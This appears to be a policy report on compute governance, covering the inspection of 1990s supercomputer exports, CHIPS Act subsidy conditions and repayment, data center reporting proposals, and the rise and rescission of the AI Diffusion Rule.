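Russia's atomic energy ministry first tried to buy American computers openly. It sought, for example, a $3.8 million Convex machine, rated at 4,564 MTOPS, for an institute partly closed to outsiders, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. After several American refusals, Russia obtained IBM computers by evading the license requirement. It installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory in the town of Sarov where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. GAO counts 17 computers, while McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16.

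In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States demanded that Russia return the exported computers, but after two years of negotiation it accepted Russia's offer to move them to a commercial computing center in the same town.

In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license to a military research institute in Changsha. China returned it to the United States by the end of November.

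Congress responded to the Russian and Chinese cases in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the seller needed a license (U.S. Code, *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*). The act also required the department to check every such computer after delivery, whether or not the export had needed a license.

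The notices caught some doubtful sales. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices in the first 13 months and found that agencies referred 101 of them for licensing. The Commerce Department approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the 101 involved buyers that had already received computers without a license under the looser rules. Some sellers responded by offering machines rated below 2,000 MTOPS.

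### How many computers the inspectors saw

The act set no deadline for the checks after delivery. In its first year, US companies reported exporting 390 computers subject to the duty, and inspectors completed checks on 104 of them.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
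| Other countries | 35 | 9 |

Outside China, then, inspectors checked about half of the computers. China had refused visits until June 1998, citing its sovereignty, and the agreement it then signed did not cover the 105 computers that had already arrived since the act took effect. Another 82 arrived after the agreement but without the Chinese end-user certificate that it required for a visit. American regulations did not require sellers to obtain the certificate until early 1999. China's refusal therefore accounts for a little over half of the missing checks in China, and the US government's delay in writing the rules accounts for most of the rest.

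The Commerce Department reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable, partly because it had not counted an inspection that found signs that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user. The department classed that check as incomplete while it investigated.

Teams of about two agents traveled for two or three weeks at a time to make the visits, and the Commerce Department complained that this took them away from investigations. It predicted that checking every machine would soon be impossible as computers became faster and cheaper, although GAO noted that the department had no analysis showing when. In January 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that about 700 inspections were overdue. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to control, but the official also said that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced ones with possible military uses. By then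 Congress had allowed the threshold for visits to rise along with the threshold for notices. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements altogether.

### What a visit could establish

Inspectors had instructions to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades and ask who had remote access. They also considered whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site, which might suggest a military user. A visit could confirm that the computer had not gone elsewhere.

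An inspection could seldom show what the computer was doing, so a machine in the right room with the right serial number could still be used for weapons calculations. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that a user could easily hide what a computer was used for and that the inspectors had no training specific to computers. Experts could have examined the machine's internal data, but that would have been expensive and intrusive.

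Checks on other controlled goods had similar weaknesses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined exports of all dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Almost all the licenses carried conditions, but the Commerce Department had checked only 428 of 7,680 licenses, or about 6%. Inspectors rated 62 checks favorable without seeing the item. Of 25 companies that the auditors visited or interviewed, only five had a copy of the license conditions. When the auditors asked one Indian company for the conditions, it gave them its sales contract.

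Unfavorable findings rarely had serious consequences. The department put the companies on a confidential watch list and examined their later applications more closely, but could still grant them licenses. Officials said no closed enforcement case had begun with one of these visits. The visits may have deterred some buyers, an effect that would not appear in case records, but buyers who learned how seldom anyone acted on the results had less reason to worry.

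### Why the thresholds went out of date

Ordinary computers quickly caught up with the ones the government was trying to control. The licensing threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 was 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996. It rose to 12,300 in July 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 during 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 in March 2002. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a license under the 1996 threshold.

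The government based its 1996 decision largely on a Stanford University study, which argued that a computer becomes difficult to control when it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through resellers. According to the study, buyers begin to replace a model after about two years on the market, and the maker loses track of the old ones. GAO complained that the study offered no empirical evidence that computers below 7,000 MTOPS had become uncontrollable. GAO's own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy unrestricted machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

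The government also had not studied beforehand how the faster computers would help foreign weapons programs. The Energy Department completed such a study only in June 1998. The department concluded that the computers could help China's nuclear program most, particularly under a testing ban, while a new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on a personal computer.

Later threshold increases relied on manufacturers' forecasts, which were sometimes premature. Officials justified the 190,000 MTOPS threshold by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be widely available. When GAO surveyed ten companies, only one had such a system, according to IT World Canada. The thresholds would have become outdated anyway, but industry had an interest in persuading the government that they would do so sooner.

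Clusters were a more fundamental problem. Engineers could link ordinary computers to work on one task, and none of the parts needed a license. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the threshold was 28,000. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the rules controlled individual machines. Clusters were an imperfect substitute because they lacked the manufacturer's software for scheduling jobs and moving data, so staff had to do much of this by hand, which a weapons laboratory with enough skilled people could manage.

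GAO's experts also thought MTOPS was a poor measure, because it depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and ignored the speed of memory and of the connections between parts. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, a measure of calculations on long numbers, and deleted the separate section of its rules on high-performance computers (Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). But BIS was still raising the computer threshold in 2016, after a report to Congress under the 1998 act (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*), and the Export Administration Regulations still required safeguard plans in August 2026.

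### Which of these problems apply to AI chips

Clustering is much less of a threat to today's controls. The supercomputer rules failed because they controlled the finished machine while its parts were on open sale, and even India's Param used American microprocessors. The current rules control the advanced chips, so a buyer who wants to link ten thousand of them still has to obtain each one under the controls. Linking weaker, uncontrolled chips is possible but takes many more of them, and Huawei, the main alternative supplier, still produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power. Clustering would become a greater threat if Chinese production grew.

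The thresholds for AI chips may go out of date too, but not yet for the reason the MTOPS thresholds did, because chips like the H100 still go mostly into data centers rather than home offices. The largest recent relaxation was a policy choice. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes. BIS has also corrected part of the problem with MTOPS by including memory bandwidth as well as processing speed in its limits for sales to China.

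The difficulties with inspection have hardly changed. China can still refuse visits, and a visit still reveals little about use. Resellers may be a bigger problem now, because far more units pass through them. Inspectors fell behind with 390 computers in a year, and Nvidia now makes millions of chips annually. Many of these chips go to large data centers, though, where one visit can cover thousands. A safeguard plan could forbid remote access to a weather computer, but a cloud company cannot accept that condition because it sells remote access.

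In 2000 GAO also described the idea of fitting exported computers with devices that would report back to the United States. The experts it consulted warned that the devices needed the buyer's cooperation, that an unsupervised buyer could tamper with them, and that they could not identify which applications a computer was running. A modern chip that signs its replies makes tampering harder, but the signature does not show which application is running.

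## The CHIPS Act and other subsidies with conditions attached

Supercomputer safeguard plans bound the buyers of finished machines, while the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 binds chipmakers that take a share of its $39 billion in federal support for chip plants in the United States. These companies accept limits on what they do in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Commerce Department can demand the money back if a company breaks them. The terms cover factories, investment and research partnerships, but give the government no information about who uses AI chips or how much computing anyone does. They are an example of how a security condition on a subsidy works, though a condition on compute would have to add that information.

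### Limits on factories and research

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, set out the detailed terms in a 2023 rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*. For ten years after the award, neither the recipient nor its corporate group may materially expand chipmaking in a country of concern. At an existing factory, a material expansion means adding a cleanroom, production line or other space that raises capacity more than 5% above the figure in the award agreement. Building a new factory also counts, under an amendment described in NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

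Chip companies had complained that routine equipment upgrades raise output a little every year. NIST agreed to count only increases that come from added space, partly because a new cleanroom is much easier to monitor than monthly production. A company can therefore get more wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) from the same floor space and stay within the limit.

The limits are looser for older, "legacy" chips, which for processors means the 28-nanometer generation or earlier. An existing legacy factory keeps its exemption until it adds new space that increases its capacity by 10% or more. A company may build a new legacy factory in a country of concern if at least 85% of the output, by value, goes into products used in that country.

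To meet the 85% test, a company has to know where its chips end up. Chipmakers told NIST that this was hard or even impossible because distributors resell chips repeatedly, and some asked to rely on their shipping records instead. NIST refused and wrote that companies could develop the means to track their products. The government was thus willing to make a subsidized manufacturer responsible for learning what happens after a resale. But the duty is narrow. It applies only to companies that want to use the exception, covers legacy chips and not AI chips, and requires companies to identify the country of use but not the user.

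During the term of its award, a recipient also may not knowingly conduct joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license know-how to one, if the work involves sensitive technology. These entities include companies based in the four countries, companies on the Entity List, and companies in which parties from those countries together hold at least 25%. Sensitive technology includes chips that BIS controls for national security or regional stability, such as advanced AI chips. NIST exempted patent licensing, standard-setting and customer service, but otherwise intended the limit to reach further than export controls, because a recipient's foreign operations may fall outside export law.

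### From notice to repayment

A recipient must notify the Commerce Department before any transaction that might expand its chipmaking in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. The chief executive certifies the notice, which names the other parties and their owners and gives the factory's current and planned capacity. The company must keep records of the transaction for seven years.

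NIST expected this system to cost very little. It assumed companies would submit at most ten notices a year, each taking about two hours to prepare, and estimated that reviewing them would cost the government about $110,000 a year. It also expected to spend little on looking for undeclared factories, because they take years to build and the trade press reports on them. A regulator monitoring compute cannot count on the press in the same way, because journalists may not notice when someone resells a server or rents computing time.

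Suppose a company has received $2 billion in subsidies and owns a factory in China that makes 14-nanometer chips, which are too advanced to count as legacy. Its agreement records a capacity of 400,000 wafers a year, so it may add space for another 20,000, or 5%. In 2027 it plans a production line that would add 30,000, or 7.5%, and notifies the department, which accepts the notice as complete on March 1.

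| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The department consults defense and intelligence officials and makes an initial decision | 90 days | May 30 |
| The company asks the department to reconsider | 14 days | June 13 |
| The department makes a final decision | 60 days | August 12 |
| The chief executive certifies that the company has dropped the plan | 45 days | September 26 |

The process takes up to 209 days, or longer if the department needs more information, because its deadlines pause while it waits. The department can suspend further payments after the initial decision. If the company builds the line anyway, it owes the full $2 billion, plus interest from the date of the final decision, even though it exceeded its allowance by only 10,000 wafers a year.

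If the company had built the line without giving notice, the department could have opened a review on its own initiative, using any information it had, including tips from outsiders. The company could still have lost the award even if it then shut the line down.

Full repayment is a strong deterrent, but officials may hesitate to impose it for a small breach while the company is still building a factory in Arizona. The rule lets the department waive some or all of the repayment if the company signs and keeps an agreement that reduces the security risk. Congress required full recovery when the recipient itself breaks the research limit, but the department can choose a lighter penalty if a parent or sister company breaks it.

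### The investment tax credit

Chipmakers can also claim a federal tax credit for what they spend on factories and equipment. The rate, originally 25%, is now 35%, according to *§48D — Advanced manufacturing investment credit*, an online copy of the tax provision. A company that claims the credit and then materially expands chipmaking in a country of concern can lose it, even if it never received a grant.

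The Treasury Department and the IRS (2024) give an example of this recapture in their final regulations. A company buys $1 million of equipment in 2025 and claims a $250,000 credit. In December 2026 it makes a prohibited expansion and does not abandon it within 45 days of a notice from the tax authorities. Its tax bill for 2026 rises by the full $250,000, and it cannot claim the credit for that year's investments. At the current credit rate, the repayment on the same equipment would be $350,000.

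The credit's ten-year period starts when the company puts the property into service, whereas the grant's starts on the date of the award. A company that won a grant in 2024 and opened the factory in 2028 would be bound until 2034 under the grant and until 2038 under the credit. Some companies asked for a single period, but the Treasury Department and the IRS replied that Congress had set the two dates separately. The agencies also considered requiring extra records but decided that the records companies ordinarily keep were enough.

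### What a condition on compute would need

A subsidized company could sell an AI chip to a buyer in Beijing without breaching its award, though the sale might well violate export controls. NIST said that the limit on licensing technology does not apply to ordinary product sales. A condition that still applied once the chips reached their users would therefore be new, and the Commerce Department would need legal authority for it.

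The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department make agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". NIST relied on this phrase when it extended the research limit to recipients' parent and sister companies, which Congress had not mentioned in that part of the Act. Using the phrase to require reports on customers' computing would go further. The department could argue that Congress passed the Act partly to give the country a secure supply of chips. A company could answer that Congress listed the security conditions it wanted and did not include such reports. The company's argument has been stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in Loper Bright that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

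The Constitution also limits the conditions that the government can attach to funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that organizations receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court held that the government may define what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. Reporting the number of chips sold is very different from stating a belief, so a compute condition would probably be more vulnerable to the argument that Congress never authorized it than to a free-speech challenge.

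The department can amend an existing award agreement only if the recipient consents, so it would have to offer something in return or wait for the next round of grants. It cannot negotiate terms for the tax credit, so Congress would have to write a reporting requirement into the tax code.

The recipient must also have the information, which favors data center operators over contract manufacturers. The penalty must remain a threat after the government's last payment. The CHIPS Act's ten-year clawback appears to do this, provided the government does not give up its rights.

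### Intel's grants become shares

In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion, which it would pay as the company reached milestones on projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. By August 2025 it had paid about $2.2 billion. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, the government then agreed to release the remaining $5.695 billion at once in return for shares, and the two sides rewrote the award agreement.

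According to Intel, the government's $8.9 billion investment was all money it had already awarded, including $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reported that the government would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The stake comes with no board seat, according to Chowdhry's *Intel* (2025), so it gives the government no new way to learn what happens inside the company.

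The amendment that Intel filed deleted the milestones, the government's claim to a share of the projects' cash flow, most workforce rules and the entire reporting annex. It kept the limits on foreign expansion, joint research and licensing, with repayment as a possible penalty. The parties had agreed to release Intel from its obligations as far as the law allowed. The department could waive terms it had negotiated, but not those Congress had put in the Act.

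If the 2024 agreement had included a duty to report on compute, it would probably have been in the reporting annex and would have lasted nine months. A condition meant to survive a change of administration or a new commercial deal therefore needs to be in a statute.

Some of the surviving terms may also be weaker than they look. Intel lists a ban on transferring control to foreign entities of concern among the restrictions that remain. But under the amendment, a breach of that ban is a default only during a "period of performance", which ends once Intel has spent as much on its projects as the maximum award. Intel certified in August 2025 that it had already done so, so the period, read literally, may be over. The limit on expanding in China is unaffected because the Act sets its length at ten years.

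The deal also changed the government's incentives. The government can no longer withhold the next installment, so its main remaining threat is to demand repayment. Because it owns about a tenth of Intel, it would bear roughly a tenth of any repayment through the value of its shares. That loss is small, and officials might be more discouraged by the embarrassment of penalizing a company the government had just invested in.

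### Security features in subsidized chips

A government could apply a subsidy condition to compute by requiring AI chips from subsidized factories to include a security feature, such as a way to check the chip's location. Intel could comply for chips it both designs and makes. A contract manufacturer makes chips that its customers design, so it could comply only by refusing designs that lack the feature.

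Nvidia or another designer could then take its order to an unsubsidized factory in Taiwan. The condition would penalize the American factories that the CHIPS Act was meant to help, and chips without the feature would still reach the market. The government could prevent this only by applying the requirement to every advanced AI chip, wherever it was made. Export controls can largely do that, but a subsidy cannot.

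The feature would also produce no information by itself. Someone would have to run the servers that contact the chip, keep the records and act on the results. The factory couldn't do this because it has no continuing connection with the chip. A subsidy could more usefully pay for developing the feature, while export rules require it. Export rules already require some chip factories to report on the designers they work for.

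### Reporting by data centers that receive public support

Data center operators are better placed to report because they know how many chips they run, who rents them and for how long. Governments help them by leasing public land, exempting servers from sales tax or connecting sites to the grid sooner. In return, an operator could report each month how many advanced AI chips are on the site, which customers use more than a set number of them, and the total hours of use.

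The type of support affects how long the government keeps its leverage. A public landlord can end a lease if the reports stop. A state can withhold a tax exemption the next time the operator replaces its servers. A faster grid connection is mostly a one-time benefit, so a connected site has little reason to keep reporting unless its agreement lets the grid operator restrict its power.

Operators could avoid the duty by declining the support, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to. State tax relief is an especially weak basis for the duty, because a state that demanded reports could lose projects to a neighbor that did not. A grid connection is harder to give up. In early 2026, the utility Dominion had about 70 gigawatts of requests from large users waiting, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served. Some operators build their own power plants to avoid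 the wait, but they usually have to pay for backup generators that a grid connection would make unnecessary.

#### Faster connection in return for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a bargain of this kind, although it concerns security rather than compute use. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, began considering a faster way to connect large users to the grid if they are willing to cut their consumption when supply is tight. IFP (2026) suggested requiring data centers that use this faster route to secure the systems that affect the grid. Operators would have to separate those systems from their office networks and AI workloads, restrict remote access, fix software flaws and report cyberattacks that could change their power use. An independent assessor would confirm the controls before the site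 received power and at intervals afterwards. Operators that waited in the ordinary queue would not have to meet these requirements.

The proposal rests on the fact that software can make thousands of AI chips in a data center stop or start within a fraction of a second, much faster than an aluminum smelter changes its power consumption. A hacker who controlled that software could use the data center to destabilize the grid. Sudden losses of demand already happen by accident. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026).

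These controls would not reveal who rents the chips or what the renters train. But the proposal would offer operators a benefit they badly want, attach duties to it and have an outside party check compliance, and a reporting duty could use the same arrangement. The main obstacle would be FERC's authority, because the agency can cite risk to the grid to justify security controls but would struggle to justify asking for a list of cloud customers that way.

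In July 2026, FERC instead ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes grid reliability standards, to file mandatory standards for large computing sites by December 31. The order prescribed no security controls and left the details to NERC. In May, NERC's drafting team had left cyber and physical security off its list of priorities for the first set of standards. IFP expected no enforceable duties before 2028.

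Mandatory standards have advantages over a bargain. Operators cannot escape them by giving up a benefit, and the penalty does not depend on the value of any subsidy. Wilson and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1,584,648 per violation per day, which comes to about $578 million for a violation that lasts a year.

The standards may also produce some information about compute as a by-product. In April, NERC proposed that sites should register if they had at least 20 megawatts of connected load and met conditions on voltage and computing equipment. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts could run roughly 14,000 of them. A register with that threshold would list most of the places in the United States where someone could train a large model, but not the chips inside or their users. FERC left NERC to set the final threshold.

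### China's condition on state-funded data centers

China has also attached a condition to data center funding, but for a different purpose. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

This condition is easier to enforce than the American ones because it falls on the organization that chooses the chips and keeps them on its premises. An inspector can check compliance by looking at the racks, without tracing resales or understanding the software. The authorities can also act before a project is finished, while the operator still needs their money and approval.

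The condition shows whose chips a data center has but not what those chips are doing. It is meant to create demand for Chinese chipmakers, but it also reduces what the United States can monitor, because American license conditions do not cover Chinese chips.

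## Data center authorizations and the AI Diffusion Rule, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, BIS offered foreign data center operators the chance to become validated end users, buyers it approves in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. In return, operators had to report their chips and customers and admit inspectors. Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the offer to most of the world and capped the purchases of anyone who declined it. BIS never enforced that rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

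### The data center validated end user program

BIS had approved companies in China as validated end users since at least 2007, and the program also covered India. In 2024, BIS added a version for data centers (Federal Register, 2024), which was open to operators in any country where advanced AI chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5.

An applicant had to name its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and disclose any dealings with companies on US sanctions lists or the Entity List. It also described its guards, access rules, network and cybersecurity, and submitted a plan showing how much compute each kind of use required. BIS could later compare this plan with the compute customers had used.

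Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments judged the application together. They also considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe use of the chips, so an application could fail because that government would not negotiate. If they approved it, they set conditions in the approval letter to suit the risk. They might exclude anyone working for a company on the Entity List or limit how much computing power the operator could supply to countries of concern.

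Twice a year, an authorized data center operator had to send BIS an inventory of its chips, with the dates they arrived and who received them. It also had to report how it was using its compute, who its customers were and what each one used. US officials could review the records on site, and BIS could suspend or revoke the authorization. The operator could not move chips within the country except to another of its own authorized sites.

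BIS expected only about ten applications. Operators in most of Western Europe had no reason to apply, because they could still buy advanced chips without a license. An operator that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary licenses.

### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a week before the Biden administration left office, gave almost every large buyer a reason to apply for authorization. It required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction but would bring large benefits in the hands of vetted companies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a more practical aim,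 which was to reduce the surplus of chips that might reach China, because Washington could not police every data center.

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy unlimited chips for use within the group, according to the rule's text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. Each buyer signed a certificate once, and the exporter sent it to BIS only if the buyer's chips reached a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

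BIS would presume denial of license applications for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. All other countries fell into a middle group, where a buyer had four ways to get American chips.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s | Main oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | Buyer's certificate, copied to BIS |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country through 2027 | 50,000 | Review of each application |
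| National authorization | 5.06 billion per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 | Security standards, reports and audits |
| Universal authorization, for companies from the first group | 7% of the company's AI compute in any one country | Depends on the company | Security standards, reports and audits |

A single company that accepted monitoring could therefore own more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary license holders in its country combined. Its chips did not count toward the country's cap. A government could as much as double that cap by giving the US government its own assurances.

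### One company's first year under the rule

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants to install 90,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 1.42 billion, by the end of 2025. It needs a national authorization, because the small-order route covers less than 2% of those chips a year and ordinary licenses for all of Malaysia are capped at 50,000 H100s.

Its application resembles the one in the 2024 program, with some additions. The company must explain how it would verify that its chips had not left Malaysia, and the rule suggests timing how long the chips take to reply to nearby secure servers. The company must also show that it does not depend on Chinese companies for advanced chips or networking equipment, and disclose Chinese investors and any joint ventures with Chinese companies. The Malaysian government probably needs an arrangement with Washington as well, and BIS can cancel the company's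 status if either government withdraws from it.

BIS approves the application in September 2025. The company's limit rises each quarter, and in the third quarter it is 1.27 billion TPP, or about 80,000 H100s. The company has to wait for the last 10,000 chips until October, when the limit rises to 1.58 billion TPP.

By January 15, 2026, the company has to meet cybersecurity requirements based on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services. Its server halls must not have windows. The company needs either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It has to vet everyone who enters the data center unescorted and exclude people who have worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

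The first report is due on the same day. It lists the chips in stock, the dates they arrived and the company's current customers. On February 1 the company files a separate count of the advanced chips it and its affiliates own, along with any they have lost, moved or sold. Chips that have failed no longer count toward the limit, and the company may replace them. Both reports are due again in the summer. The company keeps its records for five years and gives BIS access to them on request.

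An accredited outside assessor attests once a year that the company meets the cybersecurity requirements. The assessor does not check the customer list, so BIS would have to audit the list itself or trust the company. A company that breaks the rules can lose its authorization in one country or everywhere, and BIS can refuse it further licenses.

#### Less information about use

The 2024 program asked operators to describe what their customers did with the chips. The Diffusion Rule dropped that from the regular reports and restricted use directly. A validated end user needed permission to train the most powerful models outside the first group of countries, or to rent out chips for such training to a company from outside the group. CSIS puts the threshold for these models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Running a finished model for customers remained legal, so the Malaysian company could rent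 chips to a Chinese firm for that purpose, although BIS would see the firm's name on the customer list.

The company's 90,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> 8-bit operations in about six and a half days at full speed. A real training run would take longer, but a customer could still start and finish a prohibited run between two reports. The company had to keep usage logs, and BIS could have found the run in them if it had known to look. The 2024 reports would not have guaranteed discovery either, because an operator could have described a customer's work falsely, but the operator would at least have had to do so in writing.

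### Counting chips at home

American cloud companies could apply for the universal authorization, which let them build data centers in many countries after a single approval. BIS planned to decide on complete applications within 30 days. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 in the middle group as a whole, but had to keep at least half in the United States.

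These companies had to report their chips but, unlike holders of a national authorization, did not have to send BIS a regular list of customers. BIS would have known more about the customers of a Malaysian company renting out chips than about those of an American competitor in Malaysia. The American company still had to investigate its customers and show its records on request.

BIS could not check percentage limits without knowing a company's total, so the rule required each holder of a universal authorization to report the chips it had installed at each facility in the first group of countries, which included the United States. To expand in Malaysia under the authorization, an American company would have had to tell BIS about its data centers in Virginia, which are otherwise largely outside export controls. It could have kept its domestic figures private by giving up the authorization,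 but it would then have had to compete for a share of each country's cap.

### Reports from chip factories

A buyer can avoid Nvidia by designing a chip and paying a contract manufacturer to make it. The manufacturer may not realize that the designer is a front for a prohibited company, or that the chip will end up in an AI data center. BIS addressed this in a companion rule on due diligence by chip manufacturers, also issued in January 2025.

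According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires factories and the packaging companies that assemble bare circuits into finished chips to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers. The presumption holds unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for the chip, or the parties use another route that the rule allows. A factory that cannot settle the question must treat the chip as controlled, and so loses the sale.

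Factories also have to send BIS quarterly reports on their customers. BIS can use these to spot a suspicious designer before its chips reach the market, which it can't do with reports from data centers, but they provide little information about where the chips go afterward.

The factory rule outlasted the Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened it in November 2026. The rule now allows fewer ways to overcome the presumption for unapproved designers with links to countries where advanced chips need a license. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the change as a way to oversee companies that use chip factories in third countries.

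### Objections and replies

The division of countries offended some close American partners. CSIS notes that the first group left out Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members. Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore were in the middle group with Yemen. CSIS predicted that some of these countries would build their own AI industry together to depend less on Washington. It also expected the rule to encourage them to publish their models openly, because the accompanying controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, did not apply to published weights.

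Malaysia stood to lose the most. Forecasts cited by CSIS showed its data center capacity growing from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. The American cloud company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit. Nvidia objected that the rule would manipulate market outcomes and weaken American technological leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

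The security requirements also favored established American companies. Large cloud providers already had many of the necessary systems, while a new applicant in the middle group might have to replace Chinese networking equipment it had bought for its low price.

Another complaint was that the caps would allow fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculated that a country's allocation of about 50,000 H100s would cover only 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s. The total computing power would stay the same, but leading laboratories were using more each year, so a country with a fixed allowance would fall further behind them. CSIS describes this widening gap as the purpose of the caps.

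The Biden administration replied that few buyers would notice the limits. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations, were small enough to need no license. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a license for any purchase of advanced chips, would have been able to place small orders without one.

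Defenders also noted that countries in the first group already hosted more than three-quarters of the world's AI data center capacity. CSIS replied that telling a country it is unlikely to lead in AI is different from forbidding it to try.

The administration was probably right about the number of orders, but the dispute was over compute. A few very large projects can use more chips than thousands of university laboratories, and Malaysia and Oracle wanted to protect those projects. The first group already had most of the capacity, which made the caps less harmful to the world as a whole but did not help a country whose investment plans depended on exceeding them.

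### From non-enforcement to rescission

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. It promised a replacement. Nvidia welcomed the decision.

The formal rescission took another 18 months. A draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world reached interagency review, but the department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The Diffusion Rule meanwhile stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that exporters asked BIS whether an older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different section.

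Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the Commerce Department could suspend a regulation by press release. GAO decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it, because the government has five years to bring a case. The department had publicly told its staff not to enforce the rule, and it did not resume enforcement after GAO's decision. Companies that ignored the rule still faced a small risk of punishment.

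On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions and the controls on model weights. In the same document, it introduced a replacement that focuses on countries with a high risk of diversion and on remote access by Chinese companies.

BIS applied its controls on foreign-made chips worldwide but kept a license exception for manufacturing, which lets suppliers send controlled chips to private companies for development, production or storage before the final sale. Under the 2025 text, a supplier that uses this exception must be able to account for the number of chips that enter and leave each facility and update its records at least every six months. This is a modest form of compute monitoring that ends when the chips leave the warehouse for the customer.

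### Evidence from a rule without enforcement

The dispute over the Diffusion Rule is good evidence of how governments and companies react to caps and rankings, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to monitoring alone, because the loudest complaints were about how countries were grouped and how many chips each could have. An operator might well have agreed to hand over a customer list twice a year in exchange for unlimited chip purchases. A future government could test this by offering the authorizations without the national caps, although companies would then have much less reason to apply.

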